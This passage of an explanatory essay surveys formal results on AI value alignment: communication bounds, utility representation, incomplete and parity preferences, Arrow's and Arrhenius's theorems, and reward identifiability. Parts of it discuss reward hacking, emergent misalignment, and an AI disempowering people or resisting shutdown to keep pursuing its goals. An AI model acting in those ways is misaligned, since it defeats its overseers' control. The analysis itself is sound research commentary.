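He also says that the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that an AGI could stay safe. That is reasonable when we are deciding whether to build one. But Ellen claims that an AGI would *necessarily* cause human extinction, and that claim needs its own proof. The argument shows how control could fail over a long period, but not that it must.

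### The number of values as a cost

Even if an AI has enough actions, people still have to tell it what they value, and this takes more communication the more values they have. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to measure this communication by modeling alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them people and some AIs, about M objectives. Each objective gives every state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, exchange messages and revise their beliefs. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores end up within a small distance ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

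His most general result is that in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement needs at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Greater precision is cheap, since halving ε adds only one bit for each objective and pair of agents. The bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

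The N² needs some caution because the proof in the paper's first version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), adds up the communication between every pair of agents, but one message can inform several agents at once. Nayebi thinks the number of objectives is the greater problem. In a summary for LessWrong, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, he points out that AIs usually need to agree with people but not with one another, which reduces N² to N.

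These bounds don't justify Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, because the number of bits required grows in proportion to M. If the unknown constant is 1, ten agents need 1,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 million bits to agree on a thousand objectives to within about a thousandth, which is less than a typical photograph takes up. If we replace N² with N, eight billion people could each settle a thousand objectives with an AI using about 8 × 10¹³ bits in total, or 10 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

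The required communication becomes impossible only if the number of objectives is itself astronomical. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state of the world. A world described by just 300 yes/no facts has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could send even one bit about each objective, but no human brain could hold that many values either.

The bound also describes the worst case, meaning that agreement takes this many bits for some objectives and some starting beliefs. Agents that already expect the same scores don't need to exchange any bits. Nayebi defends his model as a best case in other respects, because real agents are less rational and real messages are less clear. That is true, but it doesn't mean that the beliefs of real people and AIs are as badly matched as the ones in his proof.

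One commenter on the summary made a similar point about language models. Before developers try to align such a model, they train it on around 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 10¹⁵ bits. If human values can be deduced almost entirely from this text, developers only have to get the model to use what it has already learned. Nayebi replied that this doesn't avoid the bound, because training has to resolve the same uncertainty that the conversation would have resolved. The commenter agreed but noted that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both are right, because the total number of bits can't fall below the bound, but training on ordinary text may already supply most of them.

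Nayebi's results about rare events are more worrying than his results about the number of values. He considers agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about something that happens once in a million cases, they need on the order of a million samples to find out, and proportionally more for a rarer event. He infers that reward hacking, in which an AI gets high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. The theorem shows only that sampling can't rule it out, since the AI might never find or exploit an error in the scoring. But an AI that searches hard for high scores is more likely to find such an error, as with the narrow spikes in Cross and colleagues' theorems. Nayebi sensibly recommends concentrating tests on situations where an error would be most dangerous.

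He also gives an example in which two agents with limited computing power, starting from shared beliefs, discuss a single objective. The upper limit on the number of steps in his procedure far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, though a faster procedure might exist.

Because each added value requires more communication, Nayebi proposes starting with a few that nearly everyone can accept. His AI has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. When a commenter asked where "don't kill all the humans" came in, he said it would fit under irreversible effects. Each item on such a short list has to cover a great deal, and people would still have to agree on what counts as irreversible.

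### Whether values pass through a bottleneck

Human values may also be simpler than they look. On this view, the brain steers behaviour through a small number of reward signals, and some information is lost when everything a person values is reduced to those signals. That loss would help explain why people's values seem inconsistent. Having so few signals would also make values easier to learn, because an AI would have to identify only a few underlying quantities.

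The argument relies on a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert's behaviour. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k features of the situation, the number of demonstrations is

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable loss in performance, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, learning with a thousand features requires about 21 billion demonstrations, while learning with ten requires about 120 million. The bottleneck reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of almost 200.

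Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, but an AI might succeed with fewer. So the figure of 21 billion doesn't show that complex values are out of reach, just as Nayebi's upper limit doesn't show that agreement is. The formula also assumes that someone has already chosen the right features, which is much of the difficulty.

After a few hours of research, the argument's author is confident in its direction but not in its numbers, and doesn't claim to know what the bottleneck is. The author also warns that even with a bottleneck, a mistake about its structure could still be fatal.

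Language models provide some evidence for the bottleneck. A model trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler. Researchers can often control this change by adjusting one or a few directions in the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model represents good and bad behaviour along very few dimensions.

Critics replied that a concept can be complex even if a model represents it with few dimensions. A model might have a single direction for "elephant", but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number is useful only to a system that already has a concept of elephants. Similarly, simple reward signals in the brain can produce complicated values, because what people come to value also depends on a lifetime of experience. A supporter of the argument answered that the complexity still has a limit,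 since a model that fits into 8 gigabytes contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned.

One proposed test of the bottleneck idea is to ask people to choose between pairs of options and see how quickly their other choices become predictable. If about ten dimensions are enough, the predictions should stop improving much after around 150 comparisons. That would be good evidence that people's choices vary in only a few ways, though an AI would still have to know what each of those ways means.

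## Preserving the order of preferences

A square has exactly as many points as one of its sides, so there is a bijection between them. But if each point stands for an option that somebody ranks, an AI that has to find the best option needs the ranking as well as the bijection. The simplest way to store the ranking is to give each option x a real number u(x), so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when x is better than y, and tied options get the same number. Economists call this order-preserving map a utility function. It exists for some rankings but not others, even when they rank the same set.

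### A ranking that no utility function fits

Suppose the robot's owner scores rooms for quiet and for fresh air, and each score can be any real number from 0 to 1. She prefers the quieter of two rooms, however small the difference, and considers fresh air only if they are equally quiet. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

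Cantor's method of alternating digits gives each room its own number, but it doesn't preserve her ranking. A room with quiet 0.50 and fresh air 0.90 becomes 0.5900, and one with quiet 0.51 and fresh air 0.10 becomes 0.5110. She prefers the second room, but it gets the lower number.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other method works. Let (q, a) be a room with quiet q and fresh air a, and suppose that some utility function u fits her ranking.

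1. For every level of quiet q, she prefers (q, 1) to (q, 0), because the rooms are equally quiet and one has more fresh air. So u(q, 0) is less than u(q, 1), and the numbers between them form an interval.
2. If r is a higher level of quiet than q, she prefers (r, 0) to (q, 1). The interval for r therefore lies entirely above the interval for q, and the two don't overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Choose one fraction from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, different levels of quiet get different fractions.
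4. This gives an injection from the levels of quiet into the fractions. But the fractions are countable and the real numbers from 0 to 1 are not, so no such injection exists, and neither does u.

The proof uses her ranking to work out how many separate intervals it needs, and then compares sizes. The number of rooms alone doesn't determine whether a utility function exists, because if she ranked the same rooms by the sum of their two scores, that sum would be a utility function.

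A ranking can lack a utility function even when it covers only one good. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises finance textbooks for claiming that a utility function exists whenever a person can compare all the options and does so consistently. A counterexample uses a bijection between the square and the line to copy the owner's ranking of rooms onto amounts of tea. The new ranking is bizarre but complete and consistent, and it has no utility function, although ranking the same amounts by "more is better" does have one.

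### When a utility function exists

Debreu also found the exact condition for a utility function to exist. In the version given by *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024), a complete and consistent ranking has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of benchmark options such that, whenever y is better than x, some benchmark is at least as good as x and no better than y. Part of the theorem is older than Debreu, and Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, traces the modern proof to a theorem of Cantor's about ordered sets. Mehta and Herden (1997), in *The continuous analogue and generalization of the classical Birkhoff-Milgram theorem*, extend another early result of this kind.

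Benchmarks are enough because we can use them to assign each option a utility. We list the benchmarks and give them weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For each option, a benchmark's weight counts once if the option is at least as good as the benchmark, and a second time if it is strictly better. The option's utility is the total, which never exceeds 2. If y is better than x, then y's total includes every weight in x's, plus at least one more from the benchmark between them, so y has the higher utility.

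Fractions can serve as benchmarks for amounts of money because there is a fraction between any two different amounts. No countable set of benchmarks works for the owner's lexicographic ranking. Any benchmark between (q, 0) and (q, 1) must have quiet level q, so she would need a separate benchmark for each of uncountably many levels.

If the options are countable, they can serve as their own benchmarks, so every complete and consistent ranking of a finite or countable set has a utility function, as *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) also notes.

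### Choosing without a utility function

The owner can easily choose a room, even though no utility function fits her preferences. From any finite list, she keeps the quietest rooms and then picks the one with the most fresh air. A robot could do this for her with a few lines of code.

Two numbers per room are enough to record her ranking, as long as the robot compares them in the right order. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed more generally that every complete and consistent ranking has a utility function if we let utility be a possibly infinite list of numbers and compare lists the way a dictionary compares words.

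A real machine also measures quiet and fresh air with limited precision, so it can distinguish only finitely many rooms, and one number per room is enough to rank them. Nayebi's proposed AI, for example, has five objectives in strict order of priority. If each had a whole-number score from 00 to 99, the AI could write the five scores in that order as a ten-digit number, and the better outcome would always have the higher number.

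A score that correctly ranks outcomes that are certain can still rank gambles in the wrong order. Suppose a robot puts safety before speed and scores each outcome as 100 times its safety plus its speed. It can either remove a 1-in-200 risk of losing one point of safety or gain one point of speed by finishing its chores sooner. Removing the risk raises its average score by half a point, while finishing sooner raises it by one point. If the robot maximises its average score, it will choose to finish sooner, even though safety was supposed to come first.

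Under strict priority, lower priorities matter only in a tie, so the robot would never make tea if standing still made the house even a billionth safer. Few people want that, so lexicographic preferences are probably a poor description of human values. They are still an example of a ranking that can guide action without fitting on a single scale.

### Options that a person does not rank

People also leave some pairs of options unranked. Decision theorists call a ranking complete if, for every pair, one option is better or the two are equally good. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that does not assume completeness.

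Suppose the owner has three options for the evening. The last two columns of the table combine her scores with different weights, and she considers both sets reasonable.

| Option | Fresh air | Quiet | Total if air counts double | Total if quiet counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Window closed | 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Window closed, radio on | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

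She prefers the closed window without the radio to the closed window with it, and both totals agree. She has no preference between the open window and either of the others, because the totals disagree.

A utility function, which gives each option a single number, can't represent these preferences. It would have to give the open window the same number as each of the other two options, since she doesn't rank it above or below either of them. Those two would then have the same number, but she prefers one of them. This argument is known as the small-improvement test. If two options were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Turning off the radio is an improvement, but she still doesn't prefer the improved option to the open window, so the original two options were not equally good.

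The robot can still rule out the radio, because the closed window without it is better on both totals. It can then choose either of the remaining options without going against any of her preferences.

A set of utility functions can represent any consistent incomplete ranking. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. To construct such a set, define a function for each option z that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, x scores at least as high as y on every function. If it isn't, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. In practice a few functions may be enough, as in the example.

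A single number can also preserve an incomplete ranking in one direction. If the robot adds the two totals, the open and closed windows each get 30 and the radio gets 24. The robot will then never choose an option she considers worse than another. But the sum also implies that she prefers the open window to the radio, which she doesn't, so nobody could recover her preferences from it.

Incomplete preferences can lead an agent to a worse outcome when it makes several choices. The robot might swap the closed window for the open one, and then swap the open one for the closed window with the radio on. Each swap is permissible, but the room ends up worse than it started. The robot can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse than that.

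Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise when options are unranked. Engineers mostly combine several objectives into one weighted sum, which always produces a winner or a tie. Others use Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option on the Pareto frontier and so leaves too much unranked. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, but nobody finds the choice between them difficult.

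Pareto optimisation can still help narrow a choice. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances makes access fairer but adds travel time. The researchers ruled out the policies that others beat on every count and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores highest in all of them, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent treats the choice as hard. This method, shown in the table, handles the cake correctly because every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer. It also shows that the limitation comes from using a single score, since an agent can overcome it by using several. But Wang has not tested the method, and somebody still has to decide which weights are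 reasonable.

### Options that are "on a par"

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that many unranked options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. If she is right, two careers can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the small-improvement test to show that such options are not equal, and a "chaining argument" to show that they are comparable. Suppose someone is choosing between a good career in accounting and a good one in skydiving. A terrible skydiving career is clearly worse than the accounting one, so those two are comparable. If the skydiving career then gets better in small steps until it is good, it seems unlikely that any one step could make the two careers impossible to compare, so the two good careers must also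 be comparable.

The weakness of this argument is that it resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Some philosophers think hard choices involve this kind of vagueness. A minority think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that we don't know which.

The dispute over parity does not affect whether a utility function can represent the options. Options on a par pass the small-improvement test, so no single utility function can represent them, but a set of utility functions can, as it can for incomparable options. The dispute matters more for what an agent should do next. If the agent cannot rank the options because it lacks information, it should look for more. On Chang's view, more information may not help, and people can resolve the choice by committing themselves to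 one option.

Chang has applied this view to AI. In a February 2025 talk, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she described "two fundamental mistakes about human values embedded in AI design". One is the assumption that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another, which she also criticises in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. Her alternative is the "Parity Model", a framework for designing AI systems that make decisions involving values. A British government grant for AI safety supports the project, according to *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law. According to Wang, Chang wants people to stay involved and make the hard choices themselves.

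Asking a person to decide is sensible for choices such as whom to hire, where there is time to ask. It is much less sensible for a self-driving car, and Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous. Some hard choices also don't need this care. Tossing a coin is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for the student Jean-Paul Sartre described, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother.

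Wang also notes that ordinary computer programs have made decisions for people for decades without recognising hard choices, and nobody demanded that they do so. So a failure to recognise hard choices does not by itself make a system misaligned. It becomes a more serious problem when a system makes many kinds of important decisions with little supervision.

### Combining several people's rankings

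When a robot serves several people, somebody has to combine their rankings, even if each one is complete. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a house and have to agree on a temperature:

| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 degrees | 20 degrees | 22 degrees |
| Ben | 20 degrees | 22 degrees | 18 degrees |
| Cleo | 22 degrees | 18 degrees | 20 degrees |

Ana and Cleo prefer 18 to 20, Ana and Ben prefer 20 to 22, and Ben and Cleo prefer 22 to 18. The majority preferences among the three temperatures therefore form a cycle, so majority voting produces no ranking. This is called a Condorcet paradox.

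The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. His theorem concerns functions from profiles to rankings, where a profile is a list of everyone's rankings and the output is one complete and consistent ranking for the group. Livson and Prokopenko set out four conditions that such a function should meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it gives a ranking for every possible profile.
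- Unanimity: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the group always follows.

With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no function meets all four conditions. Three options have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. There are 13²¹⁹⁷ functions from these profiles to rankings, a number with 2,448 digits, but each function breaks at least one condition.

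Every way round the theorem gives something up:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Follow Ana's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| Always rank cooler temperatures higher, whatever people want | Unanimity |
| Give points for each place in a person's ranking | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Use majority voting, but exclude certain profiles | Unrestricted domain |
| Rank one option above another only if everyone does | A complete ranking for the group |
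| Ask how strongly people feel and add up their scores | The use of rankings alone |

Giving points for each ranking works well in many elections, but it lets a third option affect which of two others wins. Suppose three people rank the temperatures 18, 20, 22 from best to worst, and two rank them 20, 22, 18. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, 20 degrees beats 18 by seven points to six. If the two people now move 22 to last place, 18 wins by eight points to seven, though nobody has changed how they rank 18 against 20.

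Excluding some profiles can be reasonable, because people usually like a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Cleo's ranking doesn't fit this pattern, because she prefers both extremes to the middle. If she ranked the temperatures 22, 20, 18 instead, majority voting would rank them 20, 22, 18, with no circle. Majority voting always produces a ranking when the number of people is odd and all their rankings fit the pattern.

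Requiring everyone to agree leaves all three temperatures in the original example unranked, since someone disagrees about every pair. The rule would still exclude 35 degrees if all three people hated it. Adding up scores avoids the theorem by using more information, but we then need a reason to think that a seven from Ana means as much as a seven from Ben.

The theorem also fails for infinitely many people, although Livson and Prokopenko report that it holds again if the voting method must be computable. With finitely many people, somebody has to choose which condition to give up. This limits every committee as well as every AI, but it doesn't prevent either from making decisions that most people can accept.

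### Ethical principles that form a circle

Circles can also arise within one person's moral principles. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) uses such theorems to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function.

The theorems come from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Simple formulas give poor answers to this question. If we maximise average happiness, for example, we should sometimes add tortured people to the world instead of happy ones. In a world of a million people with a happiness of 100, adding another million with a happiness of 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding ten people with a happiness of −1,000 lowers it only to about 99.99.

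The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that more complicated formulas can't avoid such problems either. One of his theorems, as Eckersley presents it, compares worlds like these:

| World | People in it |
|---|---|
| W1 | One million people at 100 |
| W2 | The same million at 101, plus a huge crowd at 1 |
| W3 | As many people as in W2, all at 2 |
| W4 | As many people as in W2, all at 3 |

Four principles then seem hard to deny:

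- W2 is at least as good as W1, because the original people are happier and the extra lives are worth living.
- W3 is at least as good as W2 if the crowd is large enough, because everyone is equal and almost everyone is better off.
- W4 is better than W3, because the same number of people are all happier.
- W1 is at least as good as W4, because some wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

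The first three comparisons make W4 better than W1, which contradicts the last. So no complete and consistent ranking respects all four principles. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people doesn't help, because people who hold all four principles will give answers that contain the same contradiction.

He suggests that an AI could instead leave some pairs of worlds unranked or assign probabilities to different complete rankings. He then proves that each approach must involve a minimum amount of uncertainty.

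If the AI leaves worlds unranked, it must leave at least two of the four comparisons open. If it left open only the one between W1 and W4, the other three would still make W4 better than W1, so that comparison would not be open.

If the agent uses probabilities and n principles form a circle, at least one principle must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one has a 25% chance or more of being violated.

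These results are correct, but they support a weaker conclusion than Eckersley draws. Ranking worlds by total happiness still gives a valid utility function, so the theorem does not show that none exists. Some philosophers defend this ranking even though it puts a large enough population of barely happy people above W1. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into an AI while people disagree so much. That is a good reason for caution, but it rests on the disagreement, and the mathematics adds little to it.

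An AI that leaves comparisons open also fails to satisfy the principles. Someone who believes that W3 is at least as good as W2 wants the AI to agree, and an AI that leaves the two unranked does not agree. This violation is less severe than ranking W2 above W3.

Eckersley admits that the greatest difficulty with unranked options is that the AI still has to decide what to do. He suggests that it could ask people, choose at random, do nothing or look for a clearly better option, but accepts that none of these is ideal.

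Probabilities make it easier to act, but they can lead the AI in a circle again. Suppose the AI gives a 25% probability to each of four rankings, each of which violates a different principle, so that every principle has a 75% chance of being right. If the AI compared two worlds at a time and moved to the one more likely to be at least as good, it would go from W1 to W2 to W3 to W4 and back to W1. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with moral views in place of voters. The AI could instead compare all four worlds at once and choose the one most likely to be best, but in this example they would tie. Or it could score each world under each ranking and maximise the average score, as a machine in Russell's assistance game does with its owner's possible payoffs. But the averages form a complete ranking, which Eckersley wanted to avoid.

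Many AI systems never have to compare populations of different sizes. Eckersley replies that systems for allocating medical care already make smaller decisions of this kind, and he expects similar conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. That may be true, but several goals alone don't produce an impossibility theorem. The owner who cares about quiet and fresh air can add up the two scores. A theorem requires principles that together rank the options in a circle, and someone has to find such principles in each case.

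Eckersley also offers two unproven conjectures. The first is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, because they might interfere. The second is that an agent with uncertain goals will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. But people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly every objective it might have, so the exception could cover the case that matters most. For example, an AI that is unsure whether to cure disease or protect forests can still predict that being switched off would prevent it from doing either.

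## From values to behaviour and back

A utility function ranks whole outcomes, but a robot acts one step at a time. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, engineers score each step with a reward function and the system looks for a policy with the highest long-run total. If the reward function stands for what people value, this is a map from values to behaviour, and engineers use it every day. The map is not an injection, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour, nor a surjection, because some sets of acceptable behaviour are not picked out by any reward function.

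### Four policies and uncountably many rewards

The standard setting is a finite Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions
- for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state
- a starting state, or a probability for each possible one
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for moving from state s to state s′ by action a
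- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present step. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the agent's return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Suppose the household robot puts away its owner's keys every morning and every evening, either on a hook or in a bowl. With two states (morning and evening) and two actions, it has four deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no chance: hook both times, bowl both times, hook then bowl, or bowl then hook. A reward function needs four numbers, one for each action at each time of day. These can be any real numbers, so there are uncountably many reward functions, and no function from an uncountable set to a set of four can be an injection. For example, the robot will hang up the keys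 in the morning if the hook has the higher reward, whether by 1 or by 1,000.

If the robot only has to act well, it doesn't matter which of two reward functions it has, as long as both make the same policies optimal. The difference matters when the robot has to learn its owner's values by watching her, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. If she always uses the hook, the robot can tell that she prefers it, but not by how much, so it doesn't know whether to spend an hour repairing the hook when it breaks.

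### Rewards that cancel out

Engineers often add bonuses to a reward function to speed up learning. If the robot earns a reward only for delivering tea, they might give it an extra 9 points whenever it enters the kitchen. The robot may then walk in and out of the kitchen all day. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a "potential", a function Φ that gives each state a number. Potential-based shaping adds

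γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall has a potential of 0. Entering the kitchen then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 extra points, and leaving it costs 10. The cost comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the round trip earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens over any course of events. The total of the extra rewards is

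(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The value of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make the agent choose a worse policy unless we assume more about the environment.

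Each potential gives a robot that learns by observation another set of values it could wrongly infer from the same behaviour. For example, a person who walks to the kitchen and makes tea might care only about the tea. She would behave identically if she also enjoyed entering the kitchen (9 points), disliked each further minute in it (0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1) and hated leaving (−10).

### What different evidence reveals

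Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much of a reward function each kind of evidence leaves open, even with unlimited data. Some of their results are:

| What the learner observes | What it still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Every optimal policy | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
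| The policy of a person who errs more often when options are close in value | The potential, and how reward is spread over an action's possible results |
| Comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, with errors of the same kind | Only the rewards for moves that can never happen |
| The same comparisons without any errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and at most everything except their order and sign |

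A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her values than one who makes none. In the model of error that Skalse and colleagues use, the chance that someone picks the better of two options is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in value and β measures how careful she is. With β = 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time if the difference is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. The learner can use these rates to work out how strongly she prefers the better option, whereas someone who never errs reveals only the order of her preferences. This advantage disappears if her mistakes follow some other pattern.

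An ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence pass this test when the task is to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected the evidence. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because an order of preference doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

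A change of environment is much more dangerous. Suppose opening the window brings fresh air nine times out of ten and bonfire smoke otherwise, and keeping it closed is always worth 5. The robot has watched the owner's choices and learned a reward function that fits them:

| | Fresh air | Smoke | Average with 10% smoke | Average with 50% smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's reward | 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
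| Learned reward | 0 | 80 | 8 | 40 |

Both reward functions favour opening the window, so nothing she does reveals the error. She would keep the window closed once a neighbour starts burning leaves every other day, but the robot still opens it. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. For any numbers, some reward function fits the old choices perfectly and gives those numbers as the average rewards wherever the probabilities have changed. The proof assumes that rewards depend on both the action and its result, as they do here.

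The robot could avoid this mistake by asking her whether she prefers fresh air or smoke. It could also watch her in several environments, since a reward function that fits her choices at 10% smoke may not fit her choices at 50%.

### Mistakes and goals

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their values into actions, including what kind of mistakes they make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner sees the whole policy p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation, and has to work out both R and p from it.

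Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy. If the owner makes tea every morning, at least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does what scores highest | Tea is good | Makes tea |
| Anti-rational: does what scores lowest | Tea is bad | Makes tea |
| Indifferent: makes tea whatever the scores | Nothing matters | Makes tea |

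The anti-rational explanation is available for any planner p and reward function R. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Giving −R to −p reverses the sign twice, so the resulting policy is p(R). A rational agent with reward R therefore behaves like an anti-rational agent with reward −R in every environment, so watching the owner in new situations doesn't distinguish the two explanations, as it did with the smoke. A robot that chose the wrong one would try to give her what she least wants.

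The usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule these out. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, since it adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and they find that some bad explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wanted everything she did, including her mistakes. An accurate account of her mistakes has to be much longer, because it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

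The proof that the bad explanations are simple needs only a programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. The claim that the accurate explanation is much longer is a conjecture, though it seems plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating goals from mistakes.

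Their remedy is to give the learner "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. For instance, we might assume that someone choosing between two familiar drinks usually takes the one she likes. That assumption alone rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations of the tea. The learner would still have to allow for the person's beliefs, since someone who puts salt in her tea may have mistaken it for sugar.

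Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. If she wants his money, she may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she may have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She takes the same action in both cases but reaches it by a different calculation. We could tell which calculation a computer program used by reading its code, as long as the labels meant what they appeared to mean, but doing the same with a human brain is much harder.

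The theorem is therefore a strong objection to learning values from behaviour alone. Developers can also build in assumptions and people can explain what they want, so it is only a weak objection to learning values at all. A wrong assumption can still make the robot confident in the wrong values.

### Acceptable behaviour without a reward function

Suppose the owner doesn't mind where the robot puts her keys, as long as it uses the same place morning and evening. She accepts two policies, using the hook both times or using the bowl both times. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when a Markov reward function can make all the acceptable policies, and no others, optimal.

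In this case, none can. Let a and b be the morning rewards for the hook and the bowl, and let c and d be the evening rewards for the hook and the bowl. The first day's returns are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Hook both times | a + γc |
| Bowl both times | b + γd |
| Hook, then bowl | a + γd |
| Bowl, then hook | b + γc |

Later days repeat these amounts at a discount, so the first day is enough to compare the policies. The returns of the two consistent policies add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the returns of the two mixed ones. If both consistent policies are optimal, each has the maximum return V, so the returns of the mixed policies also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V, and the mixed policies are optimal too.

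A reward function can't make the best evening action depend on what the robot did in the morning, because the evening state contains no record of it. If hanging up the keys is optimal in the morning, it remains so whichever optimal action the robot takes in the evening. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount rate or how one state leads to another doesn't remove this limitation.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward function if and only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. One such function gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. With the keys, each state can permit the hook, the bowl or both, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 sets. But four policies can form 15 non-empty sets, so six of those have no Markov reward function.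 The condition also excludes tasks that require chance, so no Markov reward function makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

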